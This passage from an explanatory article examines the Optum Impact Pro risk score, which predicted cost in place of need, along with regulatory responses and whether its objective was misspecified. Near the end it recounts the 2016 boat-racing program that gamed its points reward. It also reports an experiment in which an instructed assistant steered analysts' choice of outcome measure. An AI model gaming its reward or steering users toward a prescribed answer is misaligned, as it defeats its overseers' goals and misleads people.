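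The distortion was probably small at the hospital, where enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the observations and the researchers found no large effect of the programme on health. It could matter more where a programme is larger or more effective.

Zhang and Coston (*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, 2026) tested whether language models allow for this problem when they write prediction code. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a data dictionary and ten example rows. The healthcare task used an altered version of the 2019 study's synthetic data, and the right target was a patient's expected cost without care management. The code could estimate this cost by training only on patients outside the programme, for example, or by including enrolment as an input and setting it to zero when predicting.

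Without further guidance, none of the 180 healthcare responses from six models tested in August 2026 used a suitable method. Among five newer models tested in September, 3 of 150 responses did (2%). In another 60, the model acknowledged the problem in its explanation but did not address it in its code. On a job-training task, 78% of the newer models' responses used a suitable method, perhaps because that dataset is a standard example in research on cause and effect.

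The success rate on the healthcare task rose to 99% for the newer models and 57% for the older ones when they were given a plain description of how enrolment affects costs and how staff would use the predictions. The newer models could evidently write the right code but rarely recognised that the task called for it. Zhang and Coston had another language model grade the code without running it, and checked a sample of the grades by hand. Only about 0.9% of the healthcare records came from enrolled patients, so the mistake would probably have changed these predictions very little.

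Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would point out problems with a proxy label. Their healthcare task specified cost as the outcome, and they noted that correcting for past enrolment does not make cost a good measure of need. A response could therefore pass their test and still use cost as the label, as the 2019 score did. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly instructed the analysts' AI assistant to favour one outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts chose the favoured measure. This suggests that an analyst may not catch a poor label that an assistant suggests.

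## The vendor's reply and whether the objective was misspecified

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product in their paper. On the day the study came out, newspaper reports collected in KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* identified the seller as Optum. Optum is the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States. The day after the study came out, New York officials identified the product as Impact Pro.

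### Optum's statement

Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost". But it called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading", in a statement quoted in Susan Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Optum said the cost model was "just one of many data elements intended to be used to select patients" for such programmes, and that the most important element was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, UnitedHealth added that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do". The company also said that Impact Pro uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care, which doctors can close.

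The researchers themselves reported that the model predicted cost well, and nobody disputed this. The clinical measures may have helped doctors treat their patients, but the hospital ranked patients by the risk score. Optum's strongest point was that doctors would correct for what the score missed, and the study has data on whether they did.

### What happened when doctors chose

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients with those who would have enrolled under four simulated rules, each filling the same number of places.

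| How patients got their places | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

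The first two simulations kept the number of places at each percentile of Optum's score and changed only who received them. The last two ranked everyone with the team's own models instead of Optum's score.

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, because the Black share of the enrolled group was slightly larger than a random draw at the same scores would have produced. This may overstate their effect, because chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.83 in the paper's own test), and the paper's summary of the sample puts the Black share of the programme at 18.2%. The enrolled patients also did not have more chronic conditions than randomly chosen patients with similar scores. They cost less, perhaps partly because the eligibility rules excluded nursing home residents, whose care tends to be expensive.

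This is not a fair test of the doctors' skill, because they may have looked for patients who lacked help at home or seemed ready to work with a care manager, and a count of illnesses measures neither. Administrative rules also limited their choices. But Optum had presented doctors' judgement as the main safeguard, and at this hospital their judgement left the racial gap almost unchanged.

The simulations do offer Optum some support. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black, close to the 29.2% reached by ignoring the score. A hospital could therefore keep a cost score and still remove much of the disparity if it used good information about illness to choose among patients with similar scores. This remedy is limited at both ends of the ranking, because doctors never reviewed patients below the 55th percentile, and those above the 97th were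 identified without a review.

### Regulators, senators and the missing follow-up

On 25 October 2019, Linda Lacewell, the superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes them as calling the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". They also wrote that no health care or insurance company may "produce, rely on, or promote" an algorithm with a discriminatory effect, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). On that reading of the law, neither Optum nor the hospital could escape responsibility by blaming the other.

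Neither department appears to have published the outcome of the inquiry. In July 2024, the Department of Financial Services told insurers to test their use of AI and outside consumer data for bias. Insurers that found a disproportionate effect on a demographic group were to look for a less biased alternative. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes the guidance as covering underwriting and pricing, which do not include a hospital's selection of patients for care management.

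Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, took up the case in December 2019, writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, and the insurers UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna. Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms* says that they asked the trade commission to commit to investigating discriminatory algorithms. Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias* says that they asked the insurers whether the companies audited their tools for bias, and set a deadline of 31 December.

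By October, Optum was working on a repair with the study's researchers, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (2019) described the work as still under way in December. Optum does not seem to have announced a version of Impact Pro with a different label since. UnitedHealth Group (2021) described an internal working group on clinical bias, but in connection with removing race from an equation for kidney function. That changes a model's inputs rather than its label, and Impact Pro already excluded race.

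### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. According to an HHS letter, providers must also take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs.

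The second duty depends on a tool's inputs, but label choice bias comes from the tool's target. A provider looking only for tools that use race would have missed the 2019 algorithm. That algorithm used age and sex, so the duty arguably would have covered it, but a cost model without those inputs would be subject only to the general ban. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) observed that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considered responsible for much of the bias in health care AI.

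Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. By then HHS had taken down several of its online compliance resources and begun a large reorganisation, and the American College of Radiology found the department's enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against race discrimination.

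What counts as race discrimination is changing, however. *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers a new HHS rule on Title VI, the civil rights law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Proxies often raise this problem. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues cite *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for new staff. The prison system had used body size as a proxy for the strength the job required, instead of testing for strength, and so discriminated against women.

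The cost score excluded race, and the study offered no evidence that anyone wanted it to disadvantage Black patients. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the end of disparate impact under Title VI could weaken a federal case against such a score, even while the section on decision tools remains in force.

Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, considers how health systems can act as federal requirements narrow. The article is written for executives who buy AI tools, and it includes a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts. A buyer could use such a contract to require the vendor to disclose what a score predicts.

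### The argument for a misspecified objective

An objective is misspecified when the goal given to an optimising system differs from what its users want. The argument that this happened here is that the score was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers trained the model to predict cost. The model predicted cost accurately for both races, so the harm came from the difference between cost and need. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and most of that gap disappeared when the manufacturer changed only the label.

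A little algebra separates this kind of failure from poor training. Let X be a patient's record and f(X) the model's prediction of cost. As before, H is the number of conditions, C is the actual cost, k is a fixed cost per condition, and S = kH − C is the shortfall in spending. Then:

kE[H | X] − f(X) = E[S | X] + (E[C | X] − f(X))

The left side is the dollar amount by which the score understates the patient's expected need. The last term on the right is the model's error in predicting cost. Better training on the same records can shrink that error but cannot change E[S | X], the average shortfall among patients with that record, so even a perfect cost model would understate need by that average.

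### Whether the users wanted lower costs

The argument assumes that the hospital wanted to find the patients who needed care. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that the programme's goal was at least in part to reduce costs, and that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that reason. Under its contracts, the hospital had a financial stake in how much its patients' care cost. If it simply wanted to find expensive patients, the model did that. Critics could still object that this was an unfair way to distribute care, but their objection would be to the goal, not to how the developers had specified it.

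But a programme saves money only on costs it can prevent, and the team's avoidable-cost model identified patients with more of these costs, and more illness, than its total-cost model did. Total cost was therefore a poor label for either saving money or finding illness. A hospital that wanted to do both would also have to decide how much illness it was willing to overlook for each dollar saved, and using total cost as the label fixes that trade-off without a deliberate decision.

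### Whether the fault lay in how hospitals used the score

Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, asked in comments to Fierce Healthcare, "is it the tool or how the tool was used?" She noted that the study examined one medical centre and that good practice combines several kinds of information when choosing patients for care management.

This objection has some merit, because no label is wrong in itself. An insurer setting next year's budget should predict cost, and for that purpose Impact Pro's objective was correct. The mismatch appeared when a hospital used the same prediction to decide who needed help. The hospital also chose the cut-offs, including the score above which patients qualified for enrolment without a doctor's referral.

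Optum's own statement weakens the objection, though. It described the cost model as one of the elements "intended" for selecting patients, so the hospital was using the model for a purpose its maker had foreseen. Calling the output a risk score also made the mistake easier to make. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, drawing on their work with health organisations, imagine an auditor who asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts. The team answers that it predicts risk, and the auditor has to read the vendor's promotional materials to learn that it predicts cost.

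The objective was misspecified because the model predicted cost when the decision required a measure of need. That remains true even if the vendor and the hospital share the blame. Optum could have prevented the harm by predicting something closer to need, or the hospital could have done so by checking the scores against its own medical records.

### Whether the cause was inequality

In a commentary published in the same issue of *Science* as the study, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin attributed the algorithm's bias to social inequality. On this view, calling the objective misspecified treats a social problem as an engineering mistake.

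The equation above supports part of that view. The shortfall differs by race because Black patients receive less care for the same illness. If they received equal care, the same cost label would have produced little or no racial gap, and nobody would have noticed a problem. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise attribute label errors to structural inequality and give examples from outside medicine, such as police records, which reflect where officers look for crime as well as where people commit it.

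The label was also a cause, because changing it in the manufacturer's experiment removed most of the gap while American health care remained as unequal as before. A better label can move Black patients up a waiting list, but it does not address the missed appointments, distrust and discrimination that lowered spending on their care.

The choice of label isn't purely technical either. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues argue that a target expresses the values of whoever sets it, and that choosing cost as the target means valuing people who get care above people who need it. "Misspecification" accurately describes how the harm reached patients, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the developers made an error in a neutral calculation.

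### Genies, rewards and loopholes

The same guide compares algorithms to the literal genie in an old joke, who hears a man wish to be rich and starts calling him Rich. In the same way, the model predicted exactly what its developers had specified. Optum made this point in its defence, but the guide draws the opposite conclusion, that the people who choose the target are responsible for the result because the model will predict whatever they choose.

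The joke fits less well in two other respects. The genie exploits an ambiguous word, but "total medical cost next year" is hardly ambiguous. The mistake was the earlier decision to use cost as a stand-in for need. The man in the joke also discovers at once that his wish has gone wrong, whereas the hospital received a plausible list of patients, most of whom were really ill.

A closer comparison is with the organisations that management scholar Steven Kerr described in 1975, which reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, want good teaching but promote people for their research. Mullainathan and Obermeyer adapted Kerr's phrase for the title of a 2021 paper, *On the Inequality of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues cite it alongside a table of similar mismatches. For example, emergency departments want to see the most urgent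 patients first, but their standard triage index partly reflects the resources a patient is likely to use. Resource use varies with race and insurance among equally urgent patients. At one academic medical centre, the index identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

In Kerr's example, professors respond to their incentives by spending less time on teaching. Patients did not change their behaviour in response to the cost model, and their spending records already understated Black patients' needs before anyone trained it. Kerr's account may apply better to the companies that build risk scores. The industry benchmarked their products on how accurately they predicted cost, so a vendor had little reason to compete on how well its product identified patients' needs.

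AI researchers often illustrate misspecified objectives with systems that find loopholes. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. The researchers had not foreseen this behaviour, and a program that searched harder for points might have found stranger loopholes.

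The hospital's model learned an existing pattern in American health spending, and further training would only have brought its predictions closer to that pattern. It took no actions, so it could not search for a loophole or improve its measured performance by changing what happened to patients. The boat's failure was also easier to see, because anyone watching could tell that it was not racing. Impact Pro's cost forecasts were accurate, and the problem became visible only when the researchers compared its scores with patients' health, which it had never been trained to predict.
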